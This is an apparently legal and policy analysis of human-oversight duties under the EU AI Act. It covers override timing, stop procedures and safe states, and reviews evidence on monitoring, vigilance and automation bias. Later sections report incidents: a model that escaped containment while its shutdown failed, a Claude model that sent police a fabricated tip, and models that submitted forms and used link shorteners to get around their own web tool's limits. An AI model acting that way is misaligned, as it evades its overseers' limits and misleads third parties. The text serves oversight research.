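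A company may find it difficult to prove afterwards that its overseers had enough time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Royce Priem argued that points (d) and (e) assume a period in which intervention is possible. According to Priem, most current tools can show that somebody overrode an output but not whether the decision was still reversible at that moment. A forum comment has no legal weight, but the gap Priem describes is real. Punzi and colleagues also include logging in their questions on point (d). For each refusal, the tool could record when it produced the refusal, when a recruiter first opened the file, when the recruiter blocked the refusal and when it would otherwise have gone out. Article 26 would require the employer to keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

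### An example: 1,200 refusals an hour

The timing condition applies to an output that somebody looks at. An invented example shows why it matters whether anybody does. A lender's software refuses 1,200 credit applications an hour, and 24 of them (2 per cent) are refused wrongly. The lender's reviewers can together read 30 refusals an hour. This example generously assumes that they recognise every wrong refusal they read.

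If the person monitoring reads 30 of the 1,200 refusals each hour, chosen at random, they see 2.5 per cent of them. On average, they will therefore find 0.6 of the 24 wrong refusals an hour, or one every 100 minutes, and leave the other 23.4 unread.

Suppose first that the lender sends every refusal immediately. The reviewers then have no time to override any of them, and can only reverse the 0.6 wrong refusals they find. The Commission's 2020 White Paper accepted this arrangement for credit card applications. It may be good enough for a credit card, but it is less suitable when an applicant needs a loan that same afternoon to keep a flat.

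If the lender instead holds every refusal for 24 hours, the reviewers can override any of them before it goes out. They still find only 0.6 wrong refusals an hour, because refusals arrive forty times as fast as the reviewers can read them. A longer hold would only lengthen the queue. The delay would help them find more mistakes if the refusals came in bursts. For example, if the day's only 1,200 refusals all arrived between nine and ten in the morning, the reviewers could read 240 of them in an eight-hour day and find 4.8 of the 24 mistakes.

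The reviewers would find far more wrong refusals if they chose which ones to read. The EDPS recommends more scrutiny for high-risk cases and for those where the system has little confidence in its output. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside applicants whom the system has obviously assessed fairly, so that overseers have fewer cases to review. Suppose the lender's software flags the 30 refusals an hour with the lowest confidence, and 12 of them are wrong. The reviewers now find 12 wrong refusals an hour (30 × 40 per cent) instead of 0.6 (30 × 2 per cent), which is twenty times as many with no extra staff.

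| Arrangement | Wrong refusals found per hour | What reviewers can do about them | Wrong refusals that reach applicants per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent at once, random review | 0.6 | reverse | 24 |
| Held 24 hours, random review | 0.6 | override | 23.4 |
| Sent at once, flagged review | 12 | reverse | 24 |
| Held 24 hours, flagged review | 12 | override | 12 |

Holding refusals does little unless the lender also flags them, and if it flags them but sends them anyway, every mistake still reaches an applicant. The EDPS describes sampling as "inherently retrospective", because reviewers see decisions only after the organisation has carried them out. That is true when the lender sends refusals at once, but reviewing a sample before the lender sends them can prevent harm.

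Flagging leaves the 12 wrong refusals that the software was confident about with no chance of review, whereas random review gave each of them one chance in forty. These may also be the more worrying errors. If the software consistently underrates people who built up their credit history abroad, it may refuse them with great confidence. The EDPS warns that people outside the sample may suffer from errors nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for their group. The lender would be wise to keep a few of the 30 review places for refusals chosen at random.

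If the lender holds refusals and reviews them at random, its reviewers have the power to override *any* wrong refusal, but only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing a given one. Point (d) is mainly about the power, because "in any particular situation" most naturally means that the overseer can decide about whichever case they turn to. If it meant that they had to look at every case, a person would have to read all the outputs of every high-risk system, and there would be little point in letting the system act by default. So the lender probably satisfies point (d) even with random review, provided that it holds the refusals.

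The chance that reviewers see a case that needs overriding matters for the duty to monitor in point (a) and for effective oversight under Article 14(1). A lender whose reviewers miss 23.4 out of 24 mistakes could hardly defend its oversight as effective by pointing to the refusals they block, but it could perhaps point to what they learn. In a 40-hour week the reviewers would find about 24 wrong refusals. If 15 of those applicants had recently moved from another country, the reviewers would have good reason to have the software corrected, which could prevent far more wrong refusals than they could block one at a time.

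## Whether a person who monitors can meet the duty to interrupt

Unless somebody stops it, the lender's software will keep refusing 1,200 applications an hour while engineers investigate why it underrates newcomers. Blocking refusals one by one achieves little at that rate. For this situation, Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it come to a halt in a safe state.

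A person who can only watch the screen cannot interrupt the system, for much the same reason that they cannot override its output. But point (e) leaves more room for sharing the work, because one person can notice a fault and another can stop the system.

### Stopping a system and changing an output

In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (d) covers overriding or reversing "the output", while point (e) covers intervening in "the operation" and interrupting "the system". If a recruiter blocks one refusal, the ranking tool moves on to the next applicant, whereas interrupting the tool stops it from refusing anyone else, including applicants whose files nobody has opened.

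Intervening can be milder than interrupting. The recruiter might pause refusals for one vacancy, or switch off a feature that marks down career breaks. Under Recital 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, overseers intervene "to avoid negative consequences or risks" and stop the system "if it does not perform as intended". The "or" in point (e), like the one in point (d), more naturally gives the choice to the overseer, so the provider should offer both powers wherever both make sense. A provider might argue instead that the "or" lets it offer only the milder one.

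In a small company with only one recruiter, a recruiter who must approve every output can nearly stop the tool by withholding approval, because nothing goes out without it. If four recruiters each review a quarter of the tool's proposed rejections, one who loses confidence in the tool can hold back only their own quarter while the other three keep approving. The tool also continues to score applicants, and the scores may reach the company's records before anyone approves anything.

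With AI agents, the harm may lie in a series of actions that look innocent one at a time. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action would pass a reasonable safety check, but in that order they form a typical pattern of data theft. The post proposes requiring a decision on every consequential action to permit it, deny it or send it to a person. That decision could block the deletion. But an overseer who recognised the pattern only after approving the export would want to end the whole run instead of waiting for the agent's next request.

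A system that waits for approval is not necessarily safe either. If a surgical robot needs the surgeon's consent before each cut, withholding consent leaves the instrument inside the patient. A proper stop procedure would hold or withdraw it so that the surgeon could take over.

### The model behind point (e)

A person can only interrupt a system that keeps running by itself, which fits human-on-the-loop in the supervisory sense. Baum and Laux's definition allows for interruption, since a person on the loop may act on the process as well as on its output. They describe an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when their own assessment warrants it. If this operator halts the fleet, they act on the process.

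Halting the fleet also stops the warehouse's deliveries, and few companies would leave that decision to whoever is on shift. Deciding whether to use a system at all belongs to human-in-command. Point (e) therefore combines on-the-loop oversight with some of the authority of human-in-command, which the company has to delegate to its overseers at least for emergencies. Management could still keep the decision to restart for itself.

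*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a "span of control" as the set of control points available for a particular purpose. A "control point" is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch. The term "span of control" is useful for describing how much any one person can stop. A recruiter's span might cover their own vacancies, and the personnel director's the whole company. Neither could halt the tool for the software house's other customers, but point (e) doesn't seem to require that, because it concerns the system as the provider supplies it to one deployer.

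The specification calls controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". To be controllable, a system must be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A screen without controls meets only the first of these conditions. ISO/IEC's definition of control also includes corrective action, alongside monitoring the output and comparing it with what was expected.

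This specification is engineering guidance with limited legal weight. It came out in April 2024, before the Act became law, and it isn't a harmonised standard, so following it gives a provider no presumption of compliance. Its "controller" can be a human or "another external agent", so an automatic cut-out could count as one. But a cut-out would not by itself satisfy point (e), which requires that people can stop the system.

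### One person watches, another stops

The person who monitors the system may not have to be the one who can stop it. Article 14(4) refers to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", which could include a team in which one member monitors and another can halt the system. The plural is weak evidence for this reading, because legislators routinely use it for rules that also apply to one person. Article 26(3) is better evidence, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures.

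The Act probably allows one person to monitor and another to interrupt, provided that together they can halt the system quickly enough for their oversight to be effective. Recital 73 gives some support to the opposite view. It calls for mechanisms that inform "a natural person", in the singular, so that this person can decide whether to intervene or stop the system, which suggests that whoever has the information should also make the decision. But a recital cannot create a duty, and the person it describes could be a colleague who gets the information by phone.

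Whether the watcher can meet the duty to interrupt depends on who decides to stop the system. If the watcher can order a stop that a colleague must carry out, the watcher has a control that works through another person. If the watcher only reports a fault and the colleague decides what to do, the watcher is only monitoring, and the colleague has to be an overseer too. The requirements of Article 26(2) then also apply to the colleague, so an engineer who merely knows the password would not be enough.

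When an operator monitors the system and a colleague is responsible for stopping it, they need a channel that somebody answers whenever the system is running and that still works if the system fails. The colleague must have the authority to stop the system without convening a meeting. The operator must be free to raise an alarm that may turn out to be false, because an operator whose manager complains about every false alarm will wait until they are certain.

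The handover can go wrong. ISO/IEC define a transfer of control as one controller releasing a set of control points and another taking them over, possibly with a confirmation. Without the confirmation, each may assume that the other has acted. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a run in which a person acknowledged an alert within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

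There can still be good reasons to divide the work. The specification counts a control's side effects among its drawbacks, and stopping a system by mistake can be very damaging. If a false alarm could cut off a town's electricity, asking a second person to confirm the stop is sensible, as long as the delay is short compared with the time a real fault takes to do harm.

### An example: traffic signals

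An invented example shows why that delay matters. An AI system runs the signals at a junction that 30 vehicles cross each minute. A fault shortens the pause between one road's green light and the other's, so cars may enter before the junction has cleared. An operator notices after 40 seconds and takes another 10 seconds to switch to a fixed-time plan, a preset cycle that ignores current traffic.

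If the operator has the switch, the fault lasts 50 seconds and 25 vehicles cross in that time. If the operator must first report to a supervisor, who consults an engineer, and this adds three minutes, the fault lasts 230 seconds and 115 vehicles cross.

| Arrangement | Notice | Pass on | Switch | Fault lasts | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has the switch | 40 s | 0 s | 10 s | 50 s | 25 |
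| Colleague at the next desk has it | 40 s | 6 s | 10 s | 56 s | 28 |
| Three-minute escalation | 40 s | 180 s | 10 s | 230 s | 115 |
| Three-minute escalation, fault noticed at once | 0 s | 180 s | 10 s | 190 s | 95 |

Dividing the work makes almost no difference if the colleague sits close by and acts at once. With the long escalation, even an operator who noticed every fault instantly would do far worse than an ordinary operator with a switch. The city would gain more by moving the switch than by training its operators to be more vigilant.

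An override must come before it is too late to block the output, but the stop in this example has no such deadline. Another vehicle is exposed to the fault for every two seconds of delay, and stopping late is still better than not stopping. This makes it harder to say when a stop procedure is too slow to comply. The Act sets no time limit, so the provider would have to derive one from its own analysis of how quickly harm builds up.

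OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) reports that the company's central stopping system halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". This figure excludes the time people need to notice a problem and decide, so it corresponds to the operator's 10 seconds for switching, not to the full 50. It also concerns the company's own research computing jobs, not a high-risk system under the Act, and halting a computing job is usually much less dangerous than halting traffic signals.

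OpenAI built its system to stop model output if the stopping system itself goes down. That feature would be worth copying at the junction, where the signals could revert to the fixed-time plan whenever they lose contact with the control room. ISO/IEC call a system "out of control" when it is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, and they list interrupted communication among the causes. An operator cannot stop a system in that condition with a stop button, however quickly they reach it.

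### Why "off" may not be safe

If the operator cut the power to the signals, drivers at a busy junction would have to work out among themselves who goes first. Turning every light red would protect them for a minute or two, but then it would hold up ambulances, and impatient drivers would start to cross. The fixed-time plan makes queues longer, but it keeps traffic moving in turn.

ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". They count uncertain states as unsafe, so a provider has to know in advance what its system will do once it has halted. Read literally, the definition would exclude even the fixed-time plan, because longer queues are an unwanted consequence. The Act's aim of preventing or minimising risks suggests a more practical test, which is whether the halted system is about as safe as the circumstances allow.

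A fallback mode is what takes over when the AI system halts. The smart insulin pump in AESIA's guide could fall back on a steady background dose that a doctor had set beforehand, since switching the pump off would stop the right doses as well as the wrong ones. The pump would still work, but the AI would no longer control it, and only the AI system has to halt. Falling back on an older version of the same AI model would be harder to call a halt, and that version might well have the same fault.

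Another fallback is to give the task to a person. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes the built-in limits in the Commission's 2020 White Paper as points at which the system might hand over the decision to a human. This works well for a loan application, which can wait overnight, but a surgical robot can hand over safely only if a surgeon is ready at that moment.

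### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping a system does not undo outputs that have already taken effect. If the ranking tool rejects an applicant in the morning and the recruiter stops the tool at noon, the applicant remains rejected unless somebody also reverses the rejection under point (d).

Stopping the system may not even prevent outputs that are still waiting. If the lender's software runs day and night and holds each refusal for 24 hours, 28,800 refusals are in the queue at any time. Under random review, more than 550 of them are wrong. If the overseer halts the scoring but not the program that sends the letters, all of those refusals will go out over the next day, while everyone believes the system has stopped. The stop procedure therefore has to cover the queue too.

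Stopping a system halfway through a task can itself do damage. A recruitment program that moves applicants between lists might delete a name from one list before adding it to the other, and a stop between those two steps would lose the applicant. ISO/IEC's specification includes the term "atomic operation" for a step that a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. A provider could design each move as an atomic operation, so that the program finishes or cancels it before halting.

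### Systems that finish in a second

A stop button looks pointless for some high-risk systems. When a bank employee requests a credit score, the software may calculate it in less than a second, then remain idle until the next request. Nobody could interrupt the calculation, and there would be little reason to.

Point (e) makes more sense here if "the system" means the scoring service and not a single calculation. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight throughout the period in which a system is in use, which for credit scoring may be years. Interrupting the system would then mean stopping it from producing scores until somebody has checked it. Closing the program is enough if only one employee uses it. But if 200 branches use it, an employee who finds that it misreads foreign income can close only their own copy, and the other branches continue to get bad scores. Somebody at the bank would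 need to be able to turn off the software at every branch, and for this to be a safe state, staff would need another way to assess applicants in the meantime.

Large batches are harder to interrupt in time. Suppose a university's software ranks 9,000 applications in four minutes, once a year. An overseer is unlikely to spot a fault before the ranking finishes. The provider could make the software pause after the first 200 and wait for someone to check them, but that would put a person in the loop for the other 8,800.

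A provider could also argue that a stop is not "appropriate and proportionate" for a system like this. The argument is stronger here than for traffic signals, but only slightly, because a stop would cost so little to build. Griesel and Matschak made a related point about the White Paper, which also tied the choice of measures to proportionality. They saw limited room for gentle measures because the systems the White Paper covered were already high-risk.

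### The duty to suspend use

Article 14 requires that people can stop a system, but it does not oblige anyone to do so. The deployer's duty to suspend use comes from Article 26(5). It applies once the deployer has reason to consider that use "may" present a risk, even if the risk is uncertain and nobody has been harmed.

The organisation decides whether to suspend a system, and a suspension can last much longer than an emergency stop. A traffic operator might halt the signal software for ten minutes and then restart it. A city that suspends the software would presumably keep it out of use until someone had dealt with the risk, though Article 26(5) sets no end point.

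The paragraph also sets no time limit for suspending use. The words "without undue delay" apply only to informing the provider or distributor and the authorities, though a deployer would find it hard to justify running a system that it had just reported as a risk. Article 26(10) is stricter about police searches that use biometric identification on earlier recordings. If a judge or the responsible authority rejects the request for authorisation, the police must stop the use linked to it "with immediate effect", even if the software is working perfectly.

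A recruiter who can only monitor the tool may be the first person with a reason to suspect it. Their monitoring can therefore trigger the employer's duty to suspend its use, but only if their report reaches someone who can suspend it. Banks are partly exempt from Article 26(5) because complying with the financial sector's internal governance rules counts as fulfilling the duty to monitor. The exemption does not mention suspension, so a bank apparently still has to suspend its use of a risky scoring system.

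A system needs a stop procedure even though the deployer can always suspend use, because the deployer can suspend safely only if the provider has designed a safe way to halt. Without one, a clinic that suspended a faulty insulin pump, as the law requires, could leave its patients without insulin.

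## Evidence on whether people who monitor intervene in time

The traffic operator in the last example noticed the fault after 40 seconds, and the lender's reviewers recognised every wrong refusal they read. Real overseers may do worse. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch machines, and most of their findings are discouraging. The evidence is less clear on whether people who have to approve every output do better.

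### The hardest part with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at the two tasks it leaves them, which are checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't. Operators are left with these tasks because designers automate only what they know how to automate.

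Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. An operator who ran a plant by hand for ten years, then watched a computer run it for five, may be almost a beginner again when the computer fails. Something unusual has probably gone wrong at that point, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

Monitoring is also difficult because a company installs an automatic controller to do the job better than the operator could, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check each decision, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

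Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment. Some recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted this drop, but the researchers did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

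Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no new experiment, but it collects some early observations, for instance that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, and to assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training may favour outputs that are easy to skim. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

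### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a dial with a hand that moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. He reported in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) that people who watched the dial for two hours missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more in each half-hour after that.

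Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's results are less drastic, since even tired watchers caught more than 70 per cent of the jumps. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest maintained their initial performance. An employer could therefore prevent much of this decline by rotating staff.

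A rota does less to prevent people from missing faults because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in crowded pictures, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything start to give up the search sooner.

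This matters for the lender, whose software gets only 2 per cent of its refusals wrong. If the reviewers missed 30 per cent of the wrong refusals they read, they would find 0.42 an hour under random review instead of 0.6. With doubtful cases flagged, reviewers might read more wrong refusals, because 40 per cent of the flagged ones are wrong, and might also miss fewer, because finding mistakes regularly gives them more reason to keep looking. The exact numbers from picture searches will not apply, because reading a credit file is a different task.

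### How long drivers need

The largest body of measurements comes from studies of automated driving. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a simulator, often using a phone or playing a game, while the car drives itself. The car then signals that the person must take over, and researchers record how long they take to steer or brake.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated system. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

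The standard deviation measures differences between averages, so it understates how much individual drivers differ. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. The quickest took about 2 seconds and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. A manufacturer that planned for the average driver would leave many drivers too little time.

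These times also leave out most of what a recruiter has to do. In most of the experiments, an alarm alerts the driver that something needs attention, so the measured times exclude detection. The studies mainly measure the decision and action time in the timing condition for overrides. A hand on the wheel also doesn't prove that the driver has understood the traffic around the car.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

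Elaine Herzberg was killed in Tempe, Arizona, by a car with an automated driving system whose alarm came too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Shortly before ten at night, Uber's self-driving test car, a converted Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles (71 kilometres) per hour. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, and had a working brake. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

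| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | has just reached 44 mph | looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switches between "vehicle" and "other" | looking down |
| 2.6 | classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | looking down |
| 1.5 | classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | looking down |
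| 1.2 | classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and starts a one-second delay | looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and begins to slow down | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | disengages | takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | the car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, which made it harder to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second.

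This operator was there to monitor the car and could intervene with a working wheel and brake. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The alert could not make up for inattention, because it sounded 0.2 seconds before impact and the average takeover time in the later meta-analysis is more than thirteen times as long.

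The NTSB named the operator's distraction by the phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Some months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. An employer would be making much the same mistake if it gave a single recruiter a dashboard and a stop button and never checked whether the recruiter looked at the dashboard.

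### Correcting wrong advice

A recruiter who reads every file before deciding has no time limit for intervening, but that helps applicants only if the recruiter notices when the ranking is wrong.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave more than 500 online workers short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants who also saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but their changes to the algorithm's predictions made them less accurate overall. They could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The algorithm's advice raised their estimates for Black defendants more than for white ones.

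In a second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added decisions about loans and tried different ways of presenting the algorithm's advice, such as explaining it or having people make their own prediction first. Participants still did not rely on the algorithm more when it was right than when it was wrong. None of the participants were judges or loan officers, who might have done better.

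Expertise helps people catch an AI system's errors, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists and about 46 per cent for very experienced ones.

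In the experiment closest to the ranking tool, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs that indicated the applicants' race. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose applicants of different races at about equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people followed it in up to 90 per cent of cases. They were free to disagree, with no penalty and no deadline, which suggests that a recruiter's approval may do little to keep a biased ranking from affecting applicants.

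The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), which pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did worse on decision tasks but tended to do better on tasks that involved creating something. The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

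Wilson and colleagues, in *Humanwashing*, conclude that improved models "may actually lead to poorer outcomes". The meta-analysis supports the narrower claim that when a model improves, a person has less room to improve its results and more room to make them worse. The combined result could still be better than it was with the old model, and the combinations clearly outperformed people working alone.

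Expecting a person and a system together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding test for Article 14. Oversight aims to reduce risk, and an overseer could slightly lower average accuracy while preventing the few mistakes that would do serious harm. An average over thousands of ordinary decisions doesn't show whether that happens, but it does show that giving a person the final decision doesn't necessarily improve a system.

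### Approving compared with vetoing

None of these studies tested the same recruiters both approving decisions and vetoing them. It would be unfair to compare the poor results of drivers on the loop with an ideal approver who reads every file, or the poor results of real approvers with an ideal monitor.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) comes nearest to a direct comparison. It combines 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. More automation improved results while the machine worked, but people coped worse when it failed. Their performance when the machine failed deteriorated most when automation went from helping them understand a situation to choosing an action for them.

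That boundary differs from the one between in the loop and on the loop. A recruiter who sees "refuse" and must click "approve" has already received a choice of action, and so has a colleague who has a day to veto it. A tool that only highlights relevant parts of each CV would be on the safer side. If the result holds for recruitment, what the tool shows before the recruiter forms an opinion may matter as much as whether the recruiter or the system sends the letter.

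Approval can also become routine. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But users who rarely refuse are in much the same position as Wolfe's searchers, who rarely found a tool and began to miss the ones that were there.

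Some users move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent. So people on the loop do intervene, but the figures don't measure how many faults they missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

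The gate's one clear advantage is that refusals wait while the recruiter is away. It offers no protection when the recruiter is present but approves refusals without reading them, which heavy workloads encourage. If the lender's reviewers had to approve all 1,200 refusals an hour instead of reviewing the 30 that are flagged, they would have to work forty times as fast, let the queue keep growing, or approve most refusals unread. With the same staff, reviewing the 30 flagged refusals carefully would probably prevent more harm than rushing through all 1,200.

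### A false tip to the police

Overseers of AI agents may take much longer than a few seconds to notice an action. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's account of the test, in which the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

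According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to tell the police. The police had not known about the tip because their site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

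The tip did little damage, and this was a company's internal test, which did not involve a high-risk system under the Act. It still shows that a complete record helps little if nobody reads it in time, since the logs contained the submission. A "stop" button would have been useless because the model finished the task within moments.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. In a separate incident described by Fortune, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction to stop and wait is not a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the model can still send the form without any human contribution. With a gate, the browser or another part of the system would block the form until a person approved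 it.

Some actions of this kind are hard to recognise even for an overseer who is looking for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories, which include submitting a sensitive form and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of the model's own web tool. An overseer would probably see a shortened link as harmless unless they knew about the limit and why it was there. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

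### From the road to the desk

The most useful findings from driving studies for desk work are about attention. Watching a reliable automated system usually achieves nothing, so recruiters and drivers have the same reason to look away. In both settings, skills can fade, and people intervene less well if they have to work out the situation from scratch.

The driving figures apply poorly to desk work, where it is much easier to find time to intervene. If the tool holds a refusal for a day, nobody needs to block it within 2.72 seconds. A recruiter can also put a file aside, ask a colleague or take a break, which a driver at 44 miles an hour cannot do.

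Errors are harder to detect when reviewing hiring decisions than when supervising a self-driving car. A driver who looks up can see a pedestrian, but a recruiter who looks at a wrong refusal sees a score and a CV that may both seem reasonable. A driver who fails to take over when necessary usually finds out within seconds, whereas no alarm alerts the recruiter, and an employer rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Langer and colleagues expect overseers of autonomous vehicles to need sustained vigilance, while those who oversee hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical and moral reasoning.

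A good takeover time is therefore weak evidence that a similar arrangement would work in recruitment. Bad results deserve more weight, because if people stop watching the road when their own lives depend on it, a recruiter with no personal stake in a refusal is unlikely to watch more carefully without help.

### How to test an overseer

An auditor using the checklist, one of Langer and colleagues' two methods, could have confirmed that the Tempe car had a trained operator, a brake and a camera. But their other method, an experiment, might have exposed the problem by staging an obstacle late in a long, uneventful drive, provided the operator didn't know it was coming.

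*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three standards for successful oversight, each more demanding than the last. "Handover" means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. "Error detection" means that they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. "Synergy" means that they override bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments suggests that few decision systems would achieve synergy. Article 14 doesn't mention synergy, and error detection seems closer to what overriding an output requires.

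Their framework also helps identify where oversight failed. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer is capable of acting and that a suitable action is feasible at that moment. A bigger stop button would not have helped in any of the following three cases. In Tempe, the danger was visible through the windscreen, but the operator didn't notice it in time. Many of the radiologists saw the whole image but interpreted it wrongly. The Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides lacked the authority to act.

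Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other. The template is a more thorough checklist for recording how oversight should work, but it does not measure whether anyone catches a mistake.

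To measure how often recruiters step in, the software house could plant wrong refusals of invented applicants among the real refusals and count how many the recruiters block. It should also count the correct refusals they block, because a recruiter who blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test has to be fairly large to give a precise estimate. If a recruiter catches 8 of 10 planted mistakes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. With 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71 to 87 per cent.

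At a realistic error rate of 2 per cent, a test with 100 mistakes would need 5,000 files. The software house could save time by putting mistakes in half the files, but then the recruiters would be more alert than at work, as Wolfe's searchers were, and the tool would look better than it is. Planting a few mistakes in ordinary work over several months would be better. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

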